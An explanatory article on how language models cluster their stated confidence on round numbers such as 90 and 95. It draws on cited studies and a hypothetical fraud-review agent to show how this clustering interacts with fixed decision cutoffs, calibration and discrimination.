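# Round-number clustering in language models' stated probabilities and its effect on decision cutoffs

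## How a stated probability becomes a decision

When asked how sure it is, a large language model can write a probability in its answer, such as "90 percent". This is a *stated probability*, which research papers call verbalized confidence. Software can act on that number automatically, for instance by passing a case on only when the number reaches a fixed *cutoff*. But models use few different numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the six models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used only 15 to 28 values and favoured round ones. A value that a model states far more often than its neighbours, such as 90 or 95, is a *focal value*, and *clustering* is the concentration of answers on these values.

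In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent review its payment records, and the agent may notify an outside authority only if it puts the probability of fraud at 90 percent or more. One supplier's bank details changed twice in a month, and three payments to it fell just under the amount that needs a second signature. The agent reads the records, writes "90 percent" and sends the notice. An engineer later runs the same agent on the same records with the same instructions. This time it writes "85 percent" and sends no notice.

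### Three numbers for one case

The stated probability is the easiest number to get, because it requires only the model's text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of asking for it. The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level together. Another shows the model the finished answer in a separate chat session and asks how likely it is to be correct. Most studies ask for confidence in an answer, whereas the company wants the probability of fraud. For a yes-or-no question the conversion is easy: an agent that answers "no fraud" with 90 percent confidence has put the probability of fraud at 10 percent.

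A second number comes from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. Models write in *tokens*, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. If the engineer makes the agent answer only "yes" or "no" when asked about fraud, the probability of the token "yes" is a measure of the model's confidence that the answer is yes. Suppose "yes" gets 0.88, "no" gets 0.08 and other tokens share the rest. Dividing 0.88 by 0.96, the total for "yes" and "no", gives a *token probability* of about 92 percent for "yes".

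The engineer can read this number only if the provider exposes it. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, one of its programming interfaces can return the log probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, but newer reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before answering) may not support every setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message rejecting requests for log probabilities from reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Without that access, a developer often has only stated probabilities and repeated runs to work with, as Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*.

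Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text, across five open models and four sets of questions. The answers' mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. These answers were short phrases, so a yes-or-no question may show a smaller shift. Still, an engineer who reports a token probability of fraud has to report the prompt too.

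The third number is the share of repeated runs that say yes. Xiong and colleagues write the general form as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\},$$

where *M* is the number of runs, Ỹ is the answer in question and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 when run *i* gives that answer and 0 when it does not. Eight yeses in ten runs make 80 percent. The method works on any model whose answers vary between runs, but each run costs money and the result is coarse in its own way. Merdjanovska and colleagues took four runs per item, and four runs can yield only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, so a cutoff of 90 would demand a unanimous vote.

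Agreement between runs also differs from the probability of fraud. An agent that puts fraud at 70 percent every time it reads the records will answer "yes" in 100 percent of runs. Stated and token probabilities also differ. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between them in four models, which stated their confidence as one of ten verbal grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token-probability confidence on the same items. A cutoff of 90 percent therefore means little until the company specifies which of these numbers it applies to. In the example, it applies to the stated probability.

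### How a model writes a number

A model generates a stated probability the same way it generates any other text. Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), the Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. The evidence for closed models is indirect. Token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 group digits in threes, which would make "90" a single token, but the provider describes those counts as estimates.

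Where "90" is one token, the model chooses among whole numbers. It gives each candidate *i* a score *f*ᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(f_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)}.$$

*T* is the *temperature*. At *T* = 1, the software samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly across tokens. At *T* = 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token.

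If each digit is a separate token, the model chooses the first digit, then chooses the second based on the first. The probability of "90" is therefore the probability of a 9 multiplied by the probability of a 0 given that 9. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses this calculation to recover the probabilities of two-digit answers. The following example applies it to the supplier's case with invented probabilities.

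| First digit | Second digit, given the first | Number written | Chance at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.60) | 0 (0.55) | 90 | 0.33 |
| 9 (0.60) | 5 (0.45) | 95 | 0.27 |
| 8 (0.40) | 5 (0.90) | 85 | 0.36 |
| 8 (0.40) | 0 (0.10) | 80 | 0.04 |

At temperature 1, 60 percent of runs produce a number that permits the notice and 40 percent do not. Sampling alone can explain why the engineer got 90 on one run and 85 on the other. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of passing runs to about 69 percent, and raising it to 2 lowers the share to about 55 percent.

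At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely first digit, 9, and then the most likely digit to follow it, 0, so it writes 90 on every run, even though 85 is the most likely number in the table. A model with the same probabilities but one token for each whole number would write 85 on every run. Setting the temperature to zero therefore makes the verdict more consistent, but the verdict can depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens.

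Many engineers cannot use that setting anyway. OpenAI's reference page lists a range from 0 to 2, but a user in another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reports that gpt-5-nano rejected 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Agents also tend to reason in writing before they give a number. Sampling affects every token of that reasoning, so two runs can make different arguments before giving a number.

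### The cutoff rule

The company's rule is to notify if the stated probability *s*, in percent, is at least 90, and otherwise to do nothing. If *s* varied smoothly, a rule that required *s* to be above 90 would give almost the same results, since hardly any case would land on exactly 90. With a model that often states 90, the two rules can treat a large block of cases differently. Under the "above 90" rule, the agent's first run would also have failed.

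Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer a question if they were more than *T* percent confident and to ask for help if they were less than *T* percent confident. They varied this cutoff from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The instruction does not cover a confidence of exactly *T*, which could occur often in a model whose confidence tends to fall on round numbers.

In their experiment, the models had to rate their confidence silently and apply the cutoff themselves, and they applied it loosely. The researchers fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices, using a confidence measure taken beforehand from its token probabilities. According to the curve, when GPT-4o is 80 percent confident, it declines to answer half the time at an instructed cutoff of only about 46 percent. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the original wording and needed a paraphrase. Some of the looseness may come from the confidence measure,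 which is not the number the model formed silently. But a company that wants a cutoff of 90 percent applied exactly has good reason to make the agent write down its confidence and let ordinary software compare it with 90. The software then also needs a rule for replies in which it finds no number.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether 90 percent is a sensible cutoff depends on how good the agent's stated probabilities are. One measure is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the agent gives each of 20 suppliers a 90 percent probability of being a fraud, and investigators later establish the truth about each. If 18 are frauds, the agent is calibrated at 90 percent. If only 12 are, the true rate is 60 percent and the agent is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups cases into bins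 by stated probability and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

*Discrimination* is the ability to rank true cases above false ones. Its usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen innocent supplier, with a tie counting as half. If the agent gives three frauds 95, 90 and 80 percent, and two innocent suppliers 90 and 60 percent, there are six pairs to compare. The fraud has the higher probability in four pairs, one pair is tied at 90, and in the other the innocent supplier at 90 outranks the fraud at 80. The AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

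An agent can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If one supplier in ten is a fraud and the agent writes "10 percent" for every supplier, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it never notifies anybody. If the agent took 30 points off each of the five numbers above, its AUROC would stay at 0.75, but no fraud would reach the cutoff. A fixed cutoff therefore works only if the probabilities are both the right size and in the right order.

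Even a well-calibrated agent can send notices for cases that belong below the cutoff. When its 90s prove right nine times in ten, that is an average over every case it rounded to 90. Some of those cases may deserve 86 and others 94, but the rule sends a notice for all of them.

### Why the cutoff is round too

The company could have calculated its cutoff. If a false notice does nine times as much harm as a missed fraud, the expected harms of sending and not sending a notice are equal when the probability of fraud is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. A ratio of eight gives a cutoff of 88.9 percent, and a ratio of twelve gives 92.3 percent. Hardly anyone at the company could say whether the right ratio is eight or twelve, so someone chooses 90 because it is a round number.

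Researchers also use round numbers when they set their own cutoffs. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues uses steps of 10, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* has an inclusion threshold of 0.80, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* excludes results from some analyses when the valid answers among the top five tokens have a combined probability below 0.90. These choices are reasonable, and round cutoffs would do no harm for a finely graded quantity, but stated probabilities are not finely graded. Models and the people who write decision rules both favour numbers like 90, so a cutoff tends to fall exactly on a value that many answers share.

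The company still needs to find out how many suppliers would switch between passing and failing if it moved the cutoff slightly, from 90 to 91 or 89. It also needs to find out how often the verdict would change if the agent read the same supplier's records again.

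## How few values models use

When the cutoff moves, the number of suppliers that switch between passing and failing depends on how many share a value near it. Researchers measure this sharing in several ways, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the agent reviews ten suppliers and puts their probabilities of fraud at 95, 95, 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 85, 80 and 72 percent. A second agent reviews the same suppliers in the same order and gives 96, 95, 94, 93, 91, 89, 86, 84, 79 and 72 percent. The two estimates for each supplier differ by at most two points, but the first agent uses only five distinct values, half as many as the second.

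### Four measures of clustering

The most direct sign of rounding is the share of reports that are multiples of five. For the first agent, that share is 90 percent. Of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, 21 are multiples of five, so a model with no preference for round numbers would report one about 21 percent of the time. That baseline changes little when reports bunch at one end of the scale, because any five consecutive whole numbers include exactly one multiple of five. The measure's one weakness is that it counts every report of 100 as round, although 100 may express certainty rather than rounding.

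One measure of concentration is the share of reports that use the three most common values. The first agent's most common values are 95 (four reports), 90 (two) and 85 (two), which together make up 80 percent of its reports. The number of distinct values, five for this agent, is even easier to compute. But a value that appears once in a thousand reports adds as much to this count as one that appears four hundred times, and the count tends to grow with the number of reports.

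Entropy takes every value and its frequency into account. If value *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the reports, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The first agent's shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of about 2.12 bits (0.53 + 0.46 + 0.46 + 0.33 + 0.33, with each term rounded). An even spread over *n* values has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, so 2.12 bits corresponds to an even spread over about 4.4 values.

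| Measure | First agent | Second agent | Even spread over 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on multiples of five | 90% | 10% | 21% |
| Share of the three commonest values | 80% | 30% | 3% |
| Distinct values | 5 | 10 | 101 |
| Entropy | 2.12 bits | 3.32 bits | 6.66 bits |

The second agent's figures in the last three rows are the best possible with ten reports, so a small sample can make a model look coarser than it is. The mix of cases can also lower entropy. If nearly all the suppliers were obvious frauds, even an agent that never rounded would write mostly numbers in the high nineties. It is harder to explain a high share of reports on multiples of five by the mix of cases.

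### Six models on three sets of questions

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; first posted as *Rescaling Confidence*) has the most detailed measurements. Dai and Wang gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, 1,319 mathematical word problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Each model had to answer and then rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The temperature was zero, and the prompt did not ask for reasoning about the rating.

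| Model | Commonest value | Share at that value | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values | Share on multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% |
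| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% |

These figures are averages over the three sets of questions. On a single set, the number of distinct values ranged from 13 (Qwen3-30B on GSM8K) to 30 (Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU). Even 30 values cover less than a third of the scale, and just three values account for over three quarters of Maverick's answers.

The most common value differs between models. Both Llama models give 90 most often, which is the company's cutoff. If Maverick gave 90 as often for payment records, more than a third of suppliers would be exactly at the cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B give 100 most often, which could reflect certainty rather than rounding. Even without the 100s, about 89 percent of their answers are multiples of five, more than four times the share expected by chance.

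More random sampling reduces the clustering slightly. Dai and Wang repeated the MMLU test with two of the models at higher temperatures. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the share of stated probabilities that were multiples of five fell from 94.2 to 88.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 88.7 to 81.4 percent for Maverick. Requiring a whole number also had a limited effect. In pilot runs without that requirement, about 8 percent of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". In the main experiment, the researchers discarded replies in the wrong format.

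The paper's entropies, which range from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, are unreliable because they are too low for the shares printed beside them. GPT-5.2 put 42.1 percent of its answers on one value and 85.3 percent on three, which implies an entropy of at least 1.8 bits, but the paper reports 1.42. The shares and counts are therefore better evidence, especially where other researchers have found similar numbers.

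### Classification tasks and earlier models

Merdjanovska and colleagues found even fewer values. They asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. It used only a few more on harder and larger tasks: 11 on 2,210 reviews with five possible ratings, 12 on 6,000 questions that it had to sort by topic, and 11 on 8,604 pairs of a shopping query and a product. This suggests that the small number of values was not due to a small sample.

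The same researchers found the pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well as Qwen. Across the four tasks, the five most common values made up 92 percent of Qwen3-32B's confidence reports and 96 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the shares fell only to 89 and 90 percent. On this evidence, most of the clustering would remain in the company's agent, even though it reasons before giving a number.

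In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability that a yes-or-no label applies, as the company's question does. They pooled 11 datasets on subjects ranging from text sentiment to heart disease. Claude 3 Sonnet used 16 distinct values, Amazon's Nova Pro used 23, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 used 21. All three models are older than those in Dai and Wang's study, but the counts are similar.

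For the Qwen model, Beyazit and colleagues could also read the token probabilities behind a plain yes-or-no answer, which took 41,671 distinct values on the same pooled data. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because two token probabilities count as distinct even if they differ only in a remote decimal place, and such a small difference may be unrelated to the case. Still, the token probabilities varied between cases in ways that the model's written numbers did not.

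In 2023, Xiong and colleagues plotted the confidence that four models stated on GSM8K and found that most values were between 80 and 100 percent, often multiples of five. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for three sizes of Llama 2 on 1,221 common-sense questions. The 7-billion-parameter model gave its confidence as 0.8 in 727 answers. The 13-billion model did so in 851 and the 70-billion model in 955, or 78 percent. The larger and more accurate models clustered more strongly on these questions. This trend did not hold on all four question sets in the study, but none showed any sign that size alone would eliminate the clustering.

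### Percentages other than confidence

Language models also round percentages that don't express certainty. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models act as financial advisers to 1,000 invented clients. For each client, a model picked from 20 products, such as savings accounts and bond funds, and divided the client's money among its choices in percentages that had to total 100. The prompt did not ask for round figures. Multiples of five made up 89 to 100 percent of the allocations, depending on the model.

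Ross and Lo turn this share into a bias index,

$$b = \frac{\hat{p}_5 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20},$$

where p̂₅ is the observed share on multiples of five and 0.20 is the share they expect by chance. An index of 0 means no excess rounding and an index of 1 means that every number is a multiple of five. The four models scored between 0.87 and 1.00. The first agent in the invented example would score 0.88, and the shares that Dai and Wang report for stated confidence work out at 0.86 to 0.96. So the models rounded allocations and confidence to about the same degree.

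Allocations are weaker evidence than probabilities. Human advisers also split money into round portions, and a 25 percent holding in bonds is a choice, so it cannot be more or less accurate as an estimate can. The requirement that the percentages total 100 also raises the index slightly, because when all the holdings but one are multiples of five, the last must be too.

The amount of rounding also depends on the task. When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web before giving advice, the share of values that were multiples of five fell to between 63 and 69 percent for the three GPT-5.4 models, with an index of 0.54 to 0.61. GPT-4o's share barely changed, at 96 percent. The preference can reverse when the task is simply to choose a number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions practically never chose a multiple of ten from a range up to 100, excluding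 the ends of the range. They chose the other multiples of five about a sixth as often as an even spread would predict. Models therefore favor round numbers when they write a confidence, a probability or a share of a whole, but not in general.

Forecasting resembles the company's problem more closely, because a forecaster also assigns a probability to something not yet established. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts that tell the model not to favour round numbers unnecessarily. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites 2015 research by Mellers and colleagues, in which typical human forecasters tended to give multiples of 10 percent, while the most accurate ones, known as superforecasters, used single percentage points. The prompts and the human comparison don't show how many values a model uses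 when it forecasts.

None of the studies cited here tested judgments of guilt, or of how strongly a set of records supports an accusation. Xiong and colleagues came closest by including law exam questions, but a model can answer those from legal knowledge without weighing conflicting evidence about a person. The confidence studies also cover no model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Applying their results to a current agent that reviews suppliers is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given how many models and tasks show the same pattern. The engineer can check it easily by running the agent on a few hundred past cases and counting the values it gives.

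### Are the models simply right 95 percent of the time?

Clustering could be harmless if it reflects a model's accuracy. If GPT-5.2 has a 95 percent chance of being right on most questions, for example, it should give a probability of 95 percent on most questions, and about 95 percent of those answers should be correct. Dai and Wang calculated the accuracy of each model's answers at its most common stated probability.

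| Model | Commonest value | Right on MMLU | Right on GSM8K | Right on TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 89% | 85% | 81% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 83% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 83% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 80% | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 87% | 83% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 75% | 71% | 67% | 71% |

Every model's accuracy is lower than its stated confidence on every set of questions. GPT-5.2 is overconfident by 10 points on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21 points. A rating of 100 from Gemini also carries little information, because 79 percent of the answers it rates at 100 are correct, compared with 78 percent of all its answers.

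These figures may be unreliable. In all six models, accuracy drops by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more to TruthfulQA, which is surprisingly regular for separate measurements. Gemini's figures also conflict with the AUROC of 0.79 reported in the paper. If only 79 percent of the answers it gives with a stated confidence of 100 are right, about two thirds of its wrong answers are at 100, tied with most of the right ones, and the AUROC cannot be much above 0.6. For the AUROC to be 0.79, accuracy at 100 would have to be roughly 88 to 96 percent. Gemini would then be much less overconfident than it appears in the table, but it would still be wrong too often when it states 100.

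Older data also show accuracy below stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, the smallest Llama 2 model tested by Zhang and colleagues gave 0.8 as its confidence in 406 of 817 answers, but only 178 of the 817 were right. Even if all 178 correct answers were among those at 0.8, at most 44 percent of the answers at 0.8 were correct. Xiong and colleagues also found accuracy well below stated confidence on GSM8K.

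The reply format can also change the confidence value a model gives most often, even when its accuracy stays about the same. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for a number, it most often gave 0.8 on the common-sense questions. When they asked for a verbal expression such as "highly likely" and converted it to a number, the result was 0.9 in 1,172 of 1,221 answers. The model was right about 70 percent of the time under both formats.

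Sometimes a focal value is slightly too low, as 95 was for Qwen3-32B on the easy SST-2 task. In that test, by Merdjanovska and colleagues, the model was right on 98.7 percent of the 527 film reviews it labelled with the highest confidence, which included all of its 95s. But its expected calibration error averaged 23.5 percentage points over all four tasks.

A focal value can match a model's accuracy by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues imagine a series of larger and larger models that always state 0.9. If accuracy on a test rises from 70 to 90 percent along the series, calibration error falls to zero for the largest model, even though none of the models distinguishes safe answers from doubtful ones. So even if GPT-5.2 were right 95 percent of the time when it stated 95 percent, the clustering would still be a problem, because the same number would cover both strong and weak cases.

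## Why the numbers come out round

A model can give a strong case and a weak one the same number for two reasons. Either it doesn't represent the difference between them internally, or it does but the difference is lost when it writes the number. Better prompts or software can recover the difference only in the second case.

### From a graded signal to two digits

Models do compute finely graded signals, at least for simple questions. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed models pictures in which the evidence favoured one of two answers, sometimes strongly and sometimes barely. One task used differences in contrast, and others used size and shape. The researchers measured the gap between the scores that the model gave the two answer tokens,

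$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell_A - \ell_B.$$

A large positive gap means that the model strongly favours answer A, and a gap of zero means that it favours neither. In the earlier example, where "yes" had a probability of 0.88 and "no" had 0.08, the gap is ln(0.88/0.08), or about 2.4.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average gap grew roughly linearly with the strength of the evidence in the picture. Even among pictures with equally strong evidence, the model was more often right when the gap was larger. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correct answers, but some of the finer patterns disappeared. Judging fraud from payment records is probably closer to complex reasoning than to comparing contrast.

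The model writes its probability in a separate step, where much of the detail can be lost. Suppose an agent reviews two suppliers, and the evidence against supplier B is slightly stronger. The table gives invented probabilities for each number the agent might write for each supplier.

| | "85" | "90" | "95" | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Supplier B | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

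At temperature zero, the software writes "90" for both suppliers. The second most likely number is 85 for A and 95 for B, so the token probabilities did reflect the difference in evidence. The company sees only the "90" unless the provider exposes those probabilities.

Beyazit and colleagues examined real stated probabilities, written as decimals such as 0.95, one character at a time. For Qwen, they read the probability of each possible character at each position. Claude 3 Sonnet and Nova Pro do not expose those probabilities, so the researchers counted the characters in those models' answers. The first digit after the decimal point took all values from 0 to 9, with a slight preference for the extremes. The second digit was mostly 0 or 5 whatever the task, so most of the rounding happened there. Claude and Nova favoured 0 in that position, and Qwen favoured 5.

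The bias toward round numbers is present before the model samples a token. Dai and Wang examined the five most likely tokens at the point where two open models wrote their confidence on MMLU questions. Multiples of five held 92.4 percent of the probability on those tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1 percent for Qwen3-235B. The Maverick figure is easier to interpret, because Qwen models write "95" as two tokens and Dai and Wang do not explain how they combined the digits.

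Their temperature test supports the same conclusion, since 88.1 percent of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of five at temperature 1. Always picking the likeliest number seems to add only a few percentage points to the clustering. The exact amount is uncertain because the paper gives the same temperature-zero share for MMLU alone as for the average of all three question sets, for both models tested.

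Dai and Wang consider the token probabilities consistent with models favouring numbers that are common in their training text. They report a correlation above 0.9 between the token probability on round numbers and the share of round answers. But a model's answers come from those same token probabilities, so the correlation would be high whatever caused the preference. Testing the cause would require varying the training text, which Dai and Wang did not do.

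### Common numbers in training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, so, other things being equal, it gives a higher probability to numbers that appear often in that text. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted percentages in a million samples from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The counts peaked at multiples of 5 and 10, with large spikes at 50, 95 and 100 percent. The researchers suggest several sources for the spikes, including phrases such as "100% organic", computer code, exaggeration and the scientific term "95% confidence interval".

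The spikes at 95 and 100 match two of the most common stated probabilities, but the match is poorer elsewhere. None of Dai and Wang's six models gave 50 most often, and both Llama 4 models most often gave 90, which is not one of the three spikes. Today's models also train on text that differs from the Pile, so the exact counts may have changed.

A bigger difficulty is that overall counts do not measure how often people write a number when saying how sure they are. That frequency is the one that should matter, because a model predicts each number from its context. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in question-and-answer posts, excluding computer code. In 44, the writer negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. A model that imitated these posts closely would seldom write "100" to mean it was certain.

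Asking a model to pick any number is a cleaner test of whether it repeats the numbers most frequent in its training text, because it has no evidence to weigh. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* found that base models, which have learned only from raw text, picked multiples of ten from a range up to 100 about 0.92 times as often as an even spread would predict, and other multiples of five 1.10 times as often. If models simply repeated the most frequent numbers, both ratios should be well above 1. Training to follow instructions, which turns base models into chat models, then made round numbers rarer in this task, pushing both ratios far below 1.

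Language models seem to follow a separate convention when they choose "random" numbers. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number a total of 75,600 times, in seven languages and at six temperatures. The models often repeated the same few numbers, and the most common numbers changed with the language of the request. One model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned in writing before it answered. In about 60 percent of its calls, it considered choosing a number by instinct, and it often mentioned well-known choices such as 42 and 73. In about 10 percent, it considered and rejected a central number such as 50 or 67. Many people would also think that 73 looks more random than 50. Models appear to have learned to give different kinds of numbers for different kinds of questions, including round numbers for estimates.

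### The human habit of rounding

In ordinary speech, people use round numbers as approximations. "Ninety people came" is acceptable if 88 came, whereas "ninety-one people came" suggests that somebody counted. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites Dehaene and Mehler (1992) and Krifka (2007) for linguistic research on number frequency and rounding conventions. If models have learned this convention along with the language, "90 percent" in an answer means "about 90 percent". Beyazit and colleagues similarly suggest that models inherit rounding from human text and so write the same round number for many finer internal values.

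Research on wages shows that rounding can arise purely in the reporting. *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages* (2024) compares wages reported in a German survey with administrative records. About 60 percent of respondents rounded to the nearest €500, but the recorded wages showed no clustering on round amounts. For a model's confidence, the closest equivalent to the administrative record is a token probability. Beyazit and colleagues found that a model that stated only 21 distinct values had tens of thousands of distinct token probabilities. The analogy is imperfect because a token probability is itself an estimate, not a correct value that someone can look up.

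People also round probabilities, but less often than models do. In an experiment in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), about 55 percent of answers on a 100-point scale were multiples of five, compared with the 21 percent expected by chance. Dai and Wang found 89 to 97 percent in models. Temperature zero, at which the software always picks the most likely number, could explain part of the difference, because a model that had learned to give round answers 55 percent of the time might then give them almost always. But at temperature 1 such a model should give round answers 55 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 still gave them 88 percent of the time. Either people round more in the text that models learn from than in this experiment, or some part of the training strengthens the habit.

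Survey respondents may also simplify a scale that they find too demanding. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018), which analyses answers about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, assumes that some people do this by using only a few focal values. One sign is a dip next to a favoured number, such as fewer answers at 9 than at either 8 or 10. Stated probabilities have much deeper dips. Qwen3-32B gave 90 and 95 to film reviews but never 91, 92, 93 or 94, and the reviews themselves are unlikely to explain that gap.

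Another human habit is to say "fifty-fifty" both when the odds seem even and when one has no idea. This habit is less visible in the models. A model that had inherited it should often write 50 for questions it cannot answer, but the models in these studies mostly write 90 or more, even when they are often wrong.

The size of the rounding step may depend on where the probability falls on the scale. Jhang prints one exchange in which an OpenAI model, listed as gpt-6.1-sol, puts the probability of an unlikely statement about a keen birdwatcher at 2 percent. When asked for five estimates, it gives 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent. A person might well do the same, since 5 percent is more than double 2 percent, while 92 and 95 percent seem close together. A single exchange proves little beyond the fact that models do not always round to multiples of five. Most measurements of clustering come from the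 top of the scale, where the company's cutoff also lies.

### Is the underlying estimate coarse?

A round number would be a fair report if the model had only a rough estimate. Economists interpret some survey answers this way. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) cites Charles Manski's suggestion that people facing ambiguity may be able to give only a range for a future outcome. If respondents round to the nearest 5 percent, an answer of 5 percent means only that the probability is between 2.5 and 7.5 percent. Similarly, the agent's "90" would mean 87.5 to 92.5 percent, and the company's cutoff would be in the middle of that range.

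Unusual scales can test whether coarse estimates alone explain the clustering. Dai and Wang asked the same questions on scales with different endpoints but kept the meanings of the lowest and highest numbers the same. Suppose a model has only three levels of confidence, equivalent to 90, 95 and 100 percent. On a scale from 0 to 73, they become 66, 69 and 73, none of which is a multiple of five. If coarse estimates were the only cause, most of the round numbers should disappear.

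| Scale | Answers on multiples of five | Answers well outside the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 89–97% | 0–0.1% |
| 0 to 97 | 85–94% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0 to 73 | 71–83% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 14 to 86 | 69–80% | 2.4–6.5% |
| 7 to 79 | 70–81% | 2.1–6.1% |
| 3 to 38 | 58–68% | 8.6–21.2% |

Each row gives the lowest and highest figures among the six models. The last column counts only answers that missed the scale by more than 5 percent of its width. About a fifth of the whole numbers on every scale are multiples of five, so the models still used round numbers at about three to four times the chance rate on the most unusual ranges. The models must be biased toward the numerals themselves to some extent.

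The scale from 0 to 97 also helps explain the 100s. On the ordinary scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100, or "absolute certainty", in 68.4 percent of its answers. On the new scale, absolute certainty was 97, but 93.8 percent of Gemini's answers were multiples of five, so at most 6.2 percent could have been 97. Most of the answers that had received "absolute certainty" therefore no longer did when it was not a round number.

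Models also adapted poorly when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale. On the ordinary scale, the middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points. On a scale from 60 to 100, that range would have shrunk to about 5 points if the model had converted its confidence proportionally. It shrank to about 3 because the answers crowded towards the top.

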